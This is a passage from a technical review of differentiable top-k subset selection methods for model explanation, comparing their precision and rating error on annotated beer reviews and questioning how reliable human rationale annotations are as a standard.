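*Leveraging Recursive Gumbel-Max Trick for Approximate Inference in Combinatorial Spaces* (Struminsky, Gadetsky and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to the beer reviews. The method samples words one at a time, so the same ten words can be drawn in 3.6 million orders. Summing the probabilities of all these orders to get p(S) would take too long, so the method uses the probability of the order that was drawn. Its results on the beer data were competitive with those of a smooth approximation like L2X's.

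Wijk, Vinuesa and Azizpour (2024), in *Revisiting Score Function Estimators for k-Subset Sampling*, found a fast way to compute p(S) itself for a slightly different distribution. They selected the same 30 pixels for every image in a dataset. On handwritten digits, a classifier that saw only the selected pixels was right 62.7% of the time without control variates and 92.1% with them. Unlike most alternatives, the method also works with predictors that have no usable gradient.

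### Smoothing the choice

L2X avoids the jumps by giving the predictor a little of every word during training. SoftSub, Xie and Ermon's method, does the same without repeated draws. It adds Gumbel noise to each word's log-weight once. Taking the *k* largest totals would then give *k* different words, but that step isn't smooth. SoftSub instead applies softmax *k* times, each time reducing the weight of words that earlier rounds favoured, and adds up the results.

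Suppose three words have values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the first round, with *k* = 2 and a temperature of 1. For the second round, SoftSub multiplies each value by one minus itself and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26. Adding the two rounds gives the mask, 0.90, 0.64 and 0.46. Its values add up to 2, as they should, but they are far from a clear choice of two words. Lower temperatures make the mask sharper and the gradients noisier.

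Paulus and colleagues generalized these methods as *stochastic softmax tricks*. Let U be the vector of noisy scores and x a mask of ones and zeros. Picking the top *k* words means finding the allowed mask with the largest total U · x. The smooth version also allows fractions between the allowed masks and solves

maximize U · x − t · f(x),

where f is a function that penalizes extreme masks and t is the temperature. As t approaches zero, the solution approaches the hard choice. They tried four versions of f on the beer reviews and found no significant differences between them.

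Changing the scores did matter. In *correlated top-k*, the selector also scores each pair of neighbouring words, and a mask's total includes the pair's score if the mask contains both words. Suppose four consecutive words have scores of 2.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 1.0. Ordinary top-k with *k* = 2 picks the first and the last, for a total of 3.0. If every neighbouring pair adds 1.0, the first two words have the highest total, 3.5. The selector also learns the pair scores from the ratings, so it groups words only where this helps the predictor or does little harm.

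Sentence labels favour selectors that pick adjacent words. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) reports that a similar method that favours adjacent words overlaps better with the beer annotations, and suggests that this is why. If so, part of the gain comes from selecting runs of adjacent words, as the annotations do.

All the smooth methods have a mismatch between training and testing. Paulus and colleagues train with the soft mask and evaluate with a hard one, so during training the predictor receives faint traces of words that the hard mask later removes. The gradients are correct for the soft loss but biased for the hard one.

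### Hard picks with an approximate gradient

Another group of methods gives the predictor exactly *k* words from the start and approximates only the gradient. The crudest, the *straight-through estimator*, passes the predictor's gradient back to the scores as if the picking step weren't there. Ahmed and colleagues left it out of their comparison because earlier work had found that it performed poorly on this task.

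Niepert, Minervini and Franceschi introduced a more careful version, I-MLE, in *Implicit MLE* (2021). It only requires a way to find the highest-scoring subset. I-MLE picks the top *k* words under noisy scores, and the predictor's gradient then indicates which words it would like more or less of. I-MLE shifts the scores accordingly by a step of size λ, picks again and compares the two selections:

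gradient ≈ (first selection − second selection) / λ.

If three words have noisy scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2, and *k* = 2, the first selection contains words 1 and 2. If the predictor's gradient is −0.1, 0.4 and −0.2, less of word 2 and more of word 3 would reduce the loss. With λ = 1, the shifted scores are 2.1, 1.1 and 1.4, so the second selection contains words 1 and 3. The first selection minus the second is 0, 1, −1, so training lowers the score of word 2 and raises that of word 3. With λ = 0.1, the shifted scores are 2.01, 1.46 and 1.22. The selection stays the same, so the gradient is zero and this review does not update the selector.

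A large λ avoids zeros but increases the bias. Minervini, Franceschi and Niepert (2022), in *Adaptive Perturbation-Based Gradient Estimation for Discrete Latent Variable Models*, adjust λ automatically during training. Their version, AIMLE, increases λ when the gradients have fewer non-zero entries than a target and decreases it when they have more. The default target is an average of one non-zero entry per review.

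SIMPLE, the estimator of Ahmed and colleagues, replaces the second selection with exact probabilities. Each word has its own inclusion probability, and the selector draws from all subsets that contain exactly *k* words. With inclusion probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and *k* = 2, there are three such subsets:

| Subset | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| words 1 and 2 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.762 |
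| words 1 and 3 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.190 |
| words 2 and 3 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.048 |

Dividing each weight by their total, 0.42, gives the probability of each subset. A word's *marginal* is its chance of being in the subset. For word 1 it is (0.32 + 0.08)/0.42 = 0.952, for word 2 it is 0.810 and for word 3 it is 0.238. The marginals add up to 2. All three are higher than the original probabilities, which would yield only 1.5 words on average.

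A whole review has too many subsets to list, so SIMPLE computes the total weight by going through the words one by one and tracking the probability of having picked 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *k* words. After the first two words of the example, these probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The probability of having picked exactly two words after the third is 0.4 × 0.8 (both earlier words but not the third) plus 0.5 × 0.2 (one earlier word and the third), which is again 0.42. An 88-word review at *k* = 10 takes about 880 of these updates. SIMPLE then gets the marginals by differentiating the total.

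During training, the predictor receives a hard draw from this distribution. To compute the gradient, SIMPLE treats the draw as if it were the list of marginals, which change smoothly with the scores. This approximation still leaves some bias in the gradient.

To measure that bias, Ahmed and colleagues used a toy problem with ten items and *k* = 5, which has only 252 subsets, few enough to compute the true gradient. The score-function estimator had no bias but high variance, SoftSub had some of both, and I-MLE had very low variance but high bias. They write that SIMPLE had less bias and less variance than every other method, which can't be true of the bias if the score-function estimator has none. The average distance between a single estimate and the true gradient matters more for training, and SIMPLE's was the smallest.

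### Estimators since 2025

Researchers continue to develop such methods, often for other purposes. *Differentiable Fast Top-K Selection for Large-Scale Recommendation* (2025) presents a fast, smooth version of top-k for systems that choose which items to show a user. *Shiva-DiT* (2026) selects which parts of the input an image-generating network processes, with a gradient that lets a change in one score affect the ranking of all the others. *Reservoir of Importance* (2026) uses SoftSub's repeated softmax to learn sparse networks.

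*Differentiable Knapsack and Top-k Operators via Dynamic Programming* (2026) is closer to SIMPLE because it combines hard selections with a substitute gradient. It also covers *knapsack* problems, in which items have different sizes and the total size of the selected items must stay within a limit. For example, a selector could use word lengths as sizes to limit the number of characters in an explanation instead of the number of words.

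Explaining models is still one use of subset selectors. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) trains a network to rank features by how adding or removing them affects an existing model's output, so its target, like L2X's, is the model's behaviour. It uses Gumbel noise and a top-k choice because repeated softmaxes become slow when *k* is large.

### From a model's output to a drinker's rating

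The switch from model outputs to drinkers' ratings, described earlier, changes what the error measures. If m(X) is the output of an existing model for review X, r is the drinker's rating and g(X_S) is the predictor's guess from the picked words, the two possible losses are

(m(X) − g(X_S))² for explaining the model, and
(r − g(X_S))² for predicting the rating.

The beer experiments use the second. The mathematics of L2X still applies, because minimizing the squared error is equivalent to maximizing the lower bound if Q is a bell curve of fixed width around the guess. But the bound is now on the information that the words provide about the *rating*.

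The two losses can differ for the same words. Suppose an existing model outputs 0.6 for a review that the drinker rated 0.8, and the predictor also outputs 0.6 from ten words. The loss against the model's output is 0, so the ten words count as a perfect explanation of the model, but the loss against the drinker's rating is 0.04.

The error against ratings also has a floor that no selector can lower. Two drinkers might write much the same text and give different scores. If m*(X) is the best possible guess from the full text, the average error splits into

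E[(r − g(X_S))²] = E[(r − m*(X))²] + E[(m*(X) − g(X_S))²].

The first part is the variation in ratings that the text doesn't determine. The second combines the error from using only *k* words with the error from imperfectly predicting ratings from those words. A better predictor can lower the error without changing which words are selected, so errors from papers with different networks are weak evidence of which method selects better words. A low error also doesn't prove that the predictor relies on the words' meaning, since the choice of words can itself carry information.

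### Squared error in stars

The papers usually print the squared error multiplied by 100. For aroma at *k* = 10, Ahmed and colleagues report 2.23 for SIMPLE, which is an MSE of 0.0223. Its square root, 0.149, is in the units of the rescaled ratings. According to *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), the marks in the dataset run from 0 to 5, so 0.149 corresponds to about 0.75 stars. Paulus and colleagues say only that they normalized the ratings to between 0 and 1. If they mapped 1 star to 0 and 5 stars to 1, the same error would be 0.60 stars.

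This is a root mean squared error, so large misses count heavily. A predictor that was exactly right on three reviews out of four and 1.5 stars off on the fourth would also score 0.75. An improvement from 2.3 to 2.2 in the printed units reduces the error by less than 0.02 star.

Whether an error of 0.75 star is good depends on how much the ratings vary. A predictor that always predicted the average rating would have an MSE equal to the variance of the ratings. If the standard deviation were one star, that MSE would be 0.04, or 4.0 in the printed units, and using ten words would have reduced it by a little under half. Neither Paulus and colleagues nor Ahmed and colleagues print the variance beside their scores, or the error of a predictor that uses the whole review. Without the whole-review error, readers can't tell how much of the 0.75 star comes from hiding all but ten words.

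## What do the published precision and error scores show?

At k = 10, the most precise method that Paulus and colleagues tested was correlated top-k, which can favour neighbouring words. About 78% of the words it selected for appearance were inside the annotated text, compared with 60% for aroma, 54% for palate and 47% for taste. Its mean squared errors for these aspects, multiplied by 100 as is usual in published results, were 2.3, 2.3, 2.6 and 2.2, which correspond to typical errors of 0.74 to 0.81 stars.

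Those scores date from 2020. Follow-up papers in 2021 and 2022 added new estimators but kept the same reviews and similar small convolutional networks, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest. They show how the two measures behave but don't indicate how well a current language model would do.

Recent work on the same reviews often uses a different task. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), for example, classifies aroma reviews as positive or negative instead of predicting a rating. In one experiment, its selectors pick 20% of the text, which is 29 words in a review of average length and nearly twice the largest *k* in the older papers. Its results therefore do not extend the older series.

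The older papers also differ from one another in how they trained, chose and averaged their models. One of them, *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms* (2022), reports only the squared error.

| Study | Runs and data splits | How the model was chosen | Meaning of the ± |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | 25 runs with random settings; one split into 5,000 validation and 5,000 test reviews | lowest validation error | uncertainty from the choice among the 25 runs |
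| Struminsky and colleagues | several random seeds | validation results | standard deviation across seeds |
| Minervini and colleagues | ten models, each with its own split of the same 10,000 reviews, as in *Implicit MLE* | for I-MLE, step size with the lowest validation error | standard deviation across the ten models |
| Ahmed and colleagues | not given beside the scores | temperature picked from four values | not defined beside the scores |
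| *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms* | ten restarts | set-up of *Implicit MLE* | spread over restarts |

Paulus and colleagues chose models by validation error, without regard to precision. Their precision scores are more trustworthy as a result, because nobody tuned the selectors to pick the sentences that annotators had marked. But when two models have nearly the same validation error, the choice between them is close to random with respect to precision.

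### How large a gap has to be

Suppose two methods have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ over *n* runs each. The standard error of the gap between their averages is

√((s₁² + s₂²) / n),

and a gap smaller than about twice this value could easily be luck. With ten runs and a standard deviation of 3 points for both methods, the standard error is 1.3 points, so a gap of 2 points in precision means little and a gap of 5 probably means something.

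Paulus and colleagues calculate their margins differently. To measure how much luck mattered in picking the best of their 25 runs, they drew 25 models with replacement from the original 25, picked the best of those, and repeated this 100,000 times. The ± is the standard deviation of the picked models' test scores.

The original winner appears in 64% of such draws, so the margin depends heavily on whether the next-best models scored similarly. The precision margin is ±0.6 points for correlated top-k on aroma with the complex selector at k = 5, and ±5.3 with the simple one. Neither figure measures how much precision would change if someone retrained the winning settings from a new random start. The margin on the squared error is ±0.1 in every cell, which is too coarse to separate methods that differ by 0.1.

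None of these margins accounts for the choice of annotated reviews. If precision varied by about 30 points from one review to the next (an invented figure), an average over the 993 reviews would have a sampling error of about one point. Some of that error cancels when two methods are compared, because every method is scored on the same reviews.

### Where the two scores agree

Paulus and colleagues compared seven methods in 24 settings: four aspects, three values of *k* and two selector networks. Correlated top-k had the lowest or joint-lowest error in all 24 and the highest precision in 22. In the other two, both for the taste aspect with the complex selector, its precision was below the best method's by 0.6 points at *k* = 5 and 1.5 points at *k* = 15.

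The method that predicted ratings best also selected annotated sentences most often, even though training never used the annotations. This is the best evidence that precision and prediction error measure related things. The results also fit the common-sense view that sentences about aroma are related to the aroma rating.

But the two gains differ greatly in size. On aroma at k = 10, with the complex selector, correlated top-k had a precision of 60.2% and L2X had 44.1%. Their errors were 2.3 and 2.6, which means correlated top-k's typical prediction was about 0.05 stars closer to the true rating.

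Low precision and high error also occur together when a method trains badly. At the same *k* and on the same aspect, Minervini and colleagues got a precision of only 24.3% and an error of 5.21 from their version of the stochastic softmax trick. The five methods with errors below 2.6 all had precisions between 44% and 54%.

Within that group of five, however, the agreement disappears:

| Method (aroma, k = 10) | MSE × 100 | Precision |
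|---|---|---|
| I-MLE, central | 2.26 | 45.3% |
| I-MLE, forward | 2.37 | 48.2% |
| AIMLE, forward | 2.40 | 48.4% |
| AIMLE, central | 2.42 | 53.3% |
| SoftSub | 2.54 | 44.5% |

"Forward" approximates the gradient by shifting the scores in one direction, and "central" by shifting them in both. The rank correlation between error and precision in this table is exactly zero. Five methods are too few to prove that there is no relation, but the method with the lowest error has nearly the lowest precision.

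### Where they part

Ahmed and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that their estimator, SIMPLE, improves both error and precision "across the board". On palate at k = 10, L2X has higher precision than SIMPLE (50.4% against 44.8%), although its error is also higher (6.70 against 2.68).

The difference in precision is probably noise. L2X's precision has a standard deviation of 13.6 points, so some runs must have found the palate sentences far more often than others. If each average comes from ten runs, the 5.6-point gap in precision is 1.3 standard errors, while the gap in prediction error is about twenty. L2X's predictions were typically off by 1.29 stars and SIMPLE's by 0.82. If the palate ratings have a standard deviation below 1.29 stars, always guessing the average rating would have been more accurate than L2X.

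This case shows that a selector can pick words from the right sentences about half the time even when its predictor is close to useless. It doesn't show that L2X chose better words, and the 6.70 shouldn't be read as a measure of word choice either.

The aroma results at k = 15 are a cleaner conflict:

| Method | MSE × 100 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 3.20 ± 0.04 | 53.2% ± 1.1 |
| SoftSub | 2.52 ± 0.07 | 37.8% ± 1.7 |

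SIMPLE selected about eight of its fifteen words from aroma sentences, while SoftSub selected fewer than six, but SIMPLE's typical rating error was 0.1 stars larger. Both differences are far too large to be explained by run-to-run variation, even if each average comes from only three runs.

This example still warrants caution. SIMPLE's error was 2.27 at k = 5 and 2.23 at k = 10, so the jump to 3.20 at k = 15 is strange, and its precision rises by six points at the same step when it would normally fall. A misprint seems unlikely because Ahmed and colleagues highlight SoftSub's error as the best in that column. More likely, something about training changed at k = 15, but they don't explain the jump.

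Minervini and colleagues, who trained ten models for each method and setting, provide firmer evidence. On appearance at k = 15, the central versions of AIMLE and I-MLE had nearly equal errors, 2.195 and 2.192, but their precisions were 68.2% and 51.2%. This 17-point gap is more than five standard errors.

Across the ten I-MLE models behind that average, precision had a standard deviation of 9.3 points, while error had a standard deviation of 0.047, or less than 0.01 stars in the typical miss. Training the same method repeatedly produced selectors that differed a lot in where they picked, even though the predictor performed almost equally well each time.

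A plausible explanation is that a few words contain most of the information the predictor can use. If *gorgeous* and *dull* settle most appearance ratings, a selector with fifteen picks has many left over, all of which count toward precision. Placing them inside or outside the appearance sentence barely changes the loss, so training doesn't push them either way, and their position depends on the random initialization and the quirks of the estimator.

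Central AIMLE had the highest precision in all twelve combinations of aspect and *k*, but the lowest error in only four. In some of the other eight, it was effectively tied for the lowest error. On aroma at k = 5, however, it had 62.1% precision and an error of 2.385, while central I-MLE had 50.9% precision and an error of 2.266, and both gaps are more than five standard errors. In that case, a researcher has to choose between slightly better predictions and selections that agree more with the annotations.

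### What more words do to the scores

Precision usually falls as *k* rises, and error usually falls with it. The clearest case is correlated top-k on aroma, with the complex selector of Paulus and colleagues:

| k | Precision | Average hits | MSE × 100 | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67.9% | 3.4 | 2.5 | 0.79 stars |
| 10 | 60.2% | 6.0 | 2.3 | 0.76 stars |
| 15 | 57.7% | 8.7 | 2.1 | 0.72 stars |

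As *k* increases, the selector finds more annotated words, but they make up a smaller share of its picks. Going from five words to ten adds 2.6 annotated words, so the extra picks have a precision of about 53%. Going from ten to fifteen adds another 2.6. This is only an average rate, because a separate selector was trained for each *k* and a larger selection need not include the words in a smaller one. It suggests that the selector's first few picks are reliable and all the others somewhat less so.

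Precision falls partly because short annotated sentences limit what any selector can score at a large *k*. This limit can't fully explain the pattern, because precision doesn't fall everywhere. On taste, correlated top-k scores 45.9%, 47.3% and 45.1% with the complex selector, which is flat given the margins, and rises from 31.7% at k = 5 to 37.8% at k = 15 with the simple selector. Comparing one method's precision at k = 5 with another's at k = 15 is therefore unfair, and the size of the distortion can't be known in advance.

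Error should change more predictably as *k* rises, because a selector with fifteen picks could choose the same ten words as before and add five that the predictor learns to ignore. The best achievable error should therefore hardly ever get worse. The reported error never rises with *k* in Paulus and colleagues' results, but it does quite often in other papers. Ahmed and colleagues give L2X errors for aroma that rise from 5.75 to 6.68 to 7.71, and Minervini and colleagues find that SoftSub's error on palate rises from 2.86 to 3.14.

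When that happens, the training has failed to make use of available words. It does not mean that fifteen words contain less information about the rating than five.

### Larger networks and neighbouring words

Changing the selector's network can affect the scores more than changing the estimator. With ordinary top-k on aroma at k = 5, Paulus and colleagues tested four versions with each of two selectors. Precision was 26% to 29% with the simple selector, which scores each word alone, and 60% to 62% with the complex one, which also uses nearby words. The complex selector also lowered the error from 3.5 to 2.6 or 2.7.

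Struminsky and colleagues repeated this comparison with their own implementation. Precision at k = 5 rose from 28% to 56%, with standard deviations of about 2 points, and from 30.5% to 55.8% with their score-function method, T-REINFORCE+. Two independent sets of experiments have now found a difference of this size, making it one of the most reliable findings in this literature. The difference is also easy to understand, since *light* could describe colour, smell or body, and a selector without access to the next word can't distinguish these meanings.

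A preference for neighbouring words can have nearly the same effect. With the simple selector, switching from the best ordinary top-k to correlated top-k changed aroma precision as follows:

| k | Best ordinary top-k | Correlated top-k | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.2% | 63.1% | 34 points |
| 10 | 33.6% | 53.1% | 20 points |
| 15 | 29.2% | 45.5% | 16 points |

With the complex selector, the gains were only 6, 6 and 13 points. The two changes seem to have partly the same effect, which is to let a clear word such as *smells* influence the choice of the words around it.

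Not all of the gain comes from contiguity. The pair scores in correlated top-k depend on both words in each pair, so even the simple version has a little context that ordinary top-k lacks. The experiment adds this context and the preference for neighbouring words together. A fairer test would give ordinary top-k the same context without that preference.

At k = 5, correlated top-k with the simple selector has a precision of 63.1% and an error of 2.9, while the best ordinary top-k with the complex selector has a precision of 62.1% and an error of 2.6. Their picks land in aroma sentences about equally often, but the predictor does better with the complex selector's picks, presumably because that selector chooses more useful words within those sentences, which subset precision doesn't measure.

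Selecting neighbouring words doesn't always help much. On taste at k = 5, with the simple selector, correlated top-k gained only 1.5 points over the best ordinary version. Taste ratings remain correlated with the ratings for other aspects, so a selector that groups words may pick a phrase about one of those aspects instead.

In the wheat-beer review that Paulus and colleagues show, correlated top-k selects contiguous words for aroma, while ordinary top-k selects scattered ones. They consider the contiguous selection more interpretable. That may well be true for human readers, but they measured overlap with annotated sentences and didn't test the selections on readers.

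### The same method in different papers

Scores for methods with the same name can differ more between papers than scores for different methods do within one paper. The table gives precision and error for aroma at k = 10, using the complex selector where a paper has two.

| Method | Paulus and colleagues | Struminsky and colleagues | Ahmed and colleagues | Minervini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
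| L2X | 44.1%, 2.6 | – | 26.7%, 6.68 | – |
| SoftSub | 50.2%, 2.3 | – | 44.4%, 2.67 | 44.5%, 2.54 |
| Stochastic softmax trick (not correlated) | 51–55%, 2.3–2.4 | 49.4%, 2.55 | – | 24.3%, 5.21 |
| I-MLE | – | – | 48.0%, 2.71 | 45–48%, 2.3–2.4 |

Scores for SoftSub and I-MLE are fairly stable across papers. Between the two papers that report L2X, its precision drops by 17 points and its error more than doubles. The stochastic softmax trick does well in its original paper and in an independent reimplementation, but fails in a third paper.

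Tuning is the most obvious possible cause of the differences in scores. Paulus and colleagues searched over the learning rate, its schedule, weight decay and temperature, with 25 runs per method. Ahmed and colleagues used the standard settings from the original L2X paper and tried four temperatures. Minervini and colleagues fixed the learning rate at 0.001 and trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 10, with smaller batches. But these papers changed several things at once, so comparing them doesn't show which change caused the differences.

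Three papers compare their methods with what appears to be a single set of L2X runs. Ahmed and colleagues' numbers for L2X, SoftSub and I-MLE match those in *Implicit MLE*, including the margins. *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms* reports the same errors for aroma and credits them to *Implicit MLE*. A reader who sees the same weak L2X result in all three papers may mistake it for three independent confirmations.

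The choice of L2X baseline affects the conclusions. Identity, the method in *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms*, has errors of 2.62, 2.47 and 2.39 at the three values of *k*, and seems to beat L2X by 3 to 5 points. Most of that lead disappears against the L2X that Paulus and colleagues tuned, which has errors of 2.7, 2.6 and 2.4. The test splits differ, so even the direction of the remaining gap is uncertain.

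In the same paper, Identity subtracts the average from the word scores and rescales them before picking the top *k* words. This preserves the words' order, so the same words rank highest, but it changes the gradient that flows back to the selector. Without this step, the error at k = 10 was 4.43 instead of 2.47.

Ahmed and colleagues did not run one of the most useful comparisons, SIMPLE against correlated top-k, explaining that the code for correlated top-k was not available. In separate papers, on aroma at k = 10, SIMPLE has 47.2% precision and an error of 2.23, while correlated top-k has 60.2% precision and an error of 2.3. That looks like another tie on error with a large gap in precision, but L2X's scores differed so much between papers that I would treat it as no more than a hint.

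### Why the 2016 scores were higher

In 2016, Lei and colleagues reported precisions from 80% for palate to 96% for appearance, well above any in the later papers for the same aspects. This gap does not necessarily mean that the later methods were worse.

Their selectors took about 20 words from an average review for appearance and about ten for smell and palate, so their precision did not come from picking fewer words. The important difference is that the number of words could vary by review. When a review had only a short passage about palate, the selectors didn't have to pick words outside it, and they could select almost nothing from a review that never mentions palate.

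Their loss also penalized each switch between selected and unselected text, which favours continuous phrases, and their selector was a recurrent network that could use information from the whole review, not just nearby words. Both features should help a selector stay inside the right sentence, judging by how context and adjacency helped the fixed-*k* methods.

Finally, Lei and colleagues left out taste, the aspect on which the later methods usually have their lowest precision. That omission alone would make an average over their three aspects look better than an average over four. Their scores can be compared with those of other selectors that pick a similar share of the text and are equally free to choose how much to pick, but not with scores in a table at fixed *k*.

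## How good a standard are human annotations?

The published precision scores all assume that the human marks are correct and complete. If an annotator overlooked a relevant phrase, a selector that finds it loses points. It therefore matters how well the marks explain why a text has its label, regardless of what any model does with the text.

In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested the words that annotators marked in six datasets. The last column of the table gives their assessment of how accurately a classifier could predict the label from those words alone.

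| Dataset | Task | Average words | Share marked | Did they expect complete marks? | Accuracy from marks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | find personal attacks in Wikipedia comments | 52 | 19% | yes | poor |
| SST | judge the sentiment of film-review snippets | 19 | 35% | yes | poor |
| Movie | judge the sentiment of whole film reviews | 774 | 11% | no | strong |
| MultiRC | check an answer against a passage | 322 | 23% | yes | strong |
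| FEVER | check a claim against Wikipedia | 321 | 24% | no | strong |
| E-SNLI | decide whether one sentence supports or contradicts another | 21 | 25% | yes | mixed |

### Do the marks hold enough, and do they hold everything?

Carton and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. They recorded each classifier's confidence in its prediction given the full text, only the marked words, or only the unmarked words. If the marks are *sufficient*, confidence should hardly fall when the classifier receives only the marked words, and if they are *comprehensive*, confidence should fall sharply when those words are removed. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

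With RoBERTa, the most accurate classifier, sufficiency was 0.77 on E-SNLI and 0.85 on MultiRC. Comprehensiveness was only 0.3 to 0.5 across the datasets, so the text annotators left unmarked often still supported the label. E-SNLI had the highest comprehensiveness and Movie the second highest, although Movie's annotators were not told to mark all the evidence.

A classifier can lose confidence without giving more wrong answers. When RoBERTa saw only the marked words, its accuracy rose on MultiRC but dropped on E-SNLI. It also dropped on SST, where sufficiency was almost the same as on MultiRC. Carton and colleagues then trained new classifiers on only the marked words, so that this kind of input was no longer unfamiliar. This helped on four of the six datasets, and on three of those the new classifier beat the one trained and tested on full texts.

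These tests use a classifier in place of a human reader, which can make good marks look bad. In one E-SNLI example, a man *sits* on a couch in the first sentence and is *laying* on it in the second. The annotator marked those two words, which are enough for a person to see the contradiction. Sufficiency was only 0.002, because RoBERTa had not learned that the two postures conflict. The opposite error occurs on WikiAttack. RoBERTa predicts "no attack" for an empty text, so a friendly comment with no marks scored 0.971. After Carton and colleagues corrected for the prediction on empty text, the marks on harmless comments were barely more informative than no text.

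*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested four small language models on human marks from six datasets. On average, BERT was less confident with the marks alone than with the full text, while ModernBERT, a more recent model of similar design, was more confident. The same marks can therefore appear insufficient when tested with one model and better than the full text when tested with another. Low sufficiency is a reason to inspect the marks, but a person has to judge whether they are at fault.

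### What annotators leave out

In two of Carton and colleagues' examples, the human annotators clearly left something out. In the first, from FEVER, the claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The source text names the album in one sentence and says in the next that "it" came out on July 1, 1997. The annotated rationale, which had a sufficiency of 0.005, omits the album's title, so nobody could confirm the claim from the rationale alone.

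The second example is a WikiAttack comment that insults another editor twice, of which the annotator marked only the first insult. That insult is plainly enough to establish a personal attack, and sufficiency was a perfect 1.0. But comprehensiveness was 0.001, because removing the marked words left the second insult in the classifier's input.

Subset precision penalizes a good selector in both cases. If the selector picks the album title, which a reader needs, each word of the title counts as an error. If it picks the second insult instead of the first, its precision is 0%, although its explanation is just as good as the annotator's.

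The size of the penalty depends on how much relevant text the annotators missed. Suppose they marked half of it, and each selector's relevant picks fall evenly on the marked and unmarked halves. A selector with 90% relevant picks then scores 45%, and one with 80% relevant picks scores 40%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from ten points to five and is harder to distinguish from noise. The ranking can also change if the omissions follow a pattern. For example, if annotators tire and stop marking halfway through a review, the scores would favour any method that prefers early words.

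DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller annotations for parts of ERASER, which give an idea of how much evidence the original annotations miss. When people marked *all* the evidence, the marked share of the text rose from 7.5% to 19.1% in film reviews and from 1.4% to 4.5% in articles on medical trials. The two sets of annotations don't cover exactly the same texts, so the ratios are rough, but they suggest that the original annotators marked about a third to two fifths of the relevant words. A selector that picked only evidence, spread evenly over all of it, would therefore score under 40% against the original annotations.

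The extra marks differ between the two datasets. The medical annotators marked about five passages per question instead of 1.3, and the passages were about as long as before, so the earlier marks had missed whole passages. The film annotators marked about 12 passages per review instead of eight, and the passages were nearly twice as long, so some of the extra text is probably wording around the evidence rather than new evidence.

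Annotators can also mark too much, such as the filler words in the beer annotations. To test for this, Carton and colleagues removed words at random from the marked set and tracked both scores. When marks are redundant, sufficiency falls slowly because the remaining marked words still indicate the answer. Comprehensiveness falls quickly because even one marked word returned to the unmarked text is enough to indicate the answer. They found this pattern in all three datasets that involve judging a single text (Movie, SST and WikiAttack). They found the reverse in MultiRC and E-SNLI, which suggests that the marked words there indicate the answer only in combination.

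Incomplete annotations distort precision most when evidence is redundant, because a selector has many equally good choices and annotators may have marked only some of them. When words depend on one another, a selector can get high precision with only half of what a reader needs, for instance by picking *sits* but not *laying*.

Some labels have no evidence to mark. For example, an annotator can't highlight the absence of an attack in a polite comment. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, therefore advises researchers to check whether highlighting can explain a label before collecting highlights for it.

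### Whose marks?

Annotators also disagree with one another. DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority vote, which shows what precision a person would get under the usual scoring. It was 69% on film reviews, 65% on a set of yes/no questions called BoolQ, and 81% on E-SNLI. These figures are somewhat generous, because each person's marks also counted towards the majority. A selector with 65% precision on BoolQ would be about as close to the standard as the people who produced it. (The beer experts agreed far more closely, but on the easier question of what each sentence is about.)

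*Disagreeing Rationales* examines disagreement over rationales in hate speech, where people also disagree about the labels. It uses HateXplain, in which three annotators marked English posts, and HateBRXplain, in which two experts marked Portuguese comments. Agreement on the marked words, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.49 for the English data and 0.62 for the Portuguese. The average intersection over union between two annotators' marks was only 0.35 for the English data and 0.67 for the Portuguese.

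Researchers usually merge such marks into one standard, and the choice of method matters. In one HateXplain post about immigration, the three annotators marked six, eight and five words. All three marked four of the words, at least two marked six, and at least one marked nine. A classifier trained on majority marks selected exactly the six, while another, trained on graded marks, selected exactly the nine. Their precision depends on the merging rule:

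| Words that count as relevant | Six-word selection | Nine-word selection |
|---|---|---|
| marked by all three annotators | 67% | 44% |
| marked by at least two | 100% | 67% |
| marked by at least one | 100% | 100% |

The nine-word selection is a third wrong or entirely right, though neither the post nor the annotators have changed.

The graded alternative, which *Disagreeing Rationales* calls a soft rationale, preserves disagreement between annotators. If one in three annotators marked a word, its value is 0.33 instead of 0 or 1. The study scored explanations against yes/no marks with token F1 and an F1 based on intersection over union (IOU-F1), and against graded marks with AUPRC.

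All three are meant to measure agreement with people, but they did not always move together:

| Pair of measures | Correlation, HateXplain | Correlation, HateBRXplain |
|---|---|---|
| IOU-F1 and token F1 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| token F1 and AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| IOU-F1 and AUPRC | 0.01 | 0.35 |

The correlation of 0.01 comes from about ten model configurations, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.6. Individual results still show that a ranking can reverse depending on which measure is reported. One method, MRP, first trains a network to predict the human marks and then to classify posts. When it was trained on majority marks, its IOU-F1 on HateXplain was 0.14 and its AUPRC was 0.75. When it was trained on every word that anyone had marked, the scores were 0.50 and 0.24.

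The study concludes that softer marks generally lead to better scores. On the Portuguese data, however, where the experts agreed more, the best IOU-F1 and the best AUPRC both came from a model trained on plain yes/no marks.

Agreement is also low outside hate speech. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) had four people mark relevant text in eight datasets of questions, sentiment and inference. Alpha was 0.66 on one set of easy science questions and between 0.29 and 0.41 on the other seven. The annotators shared only three texts per dataset, so the individual figures are unreliable, but seven low results out of eight are hard to attribute to chance.

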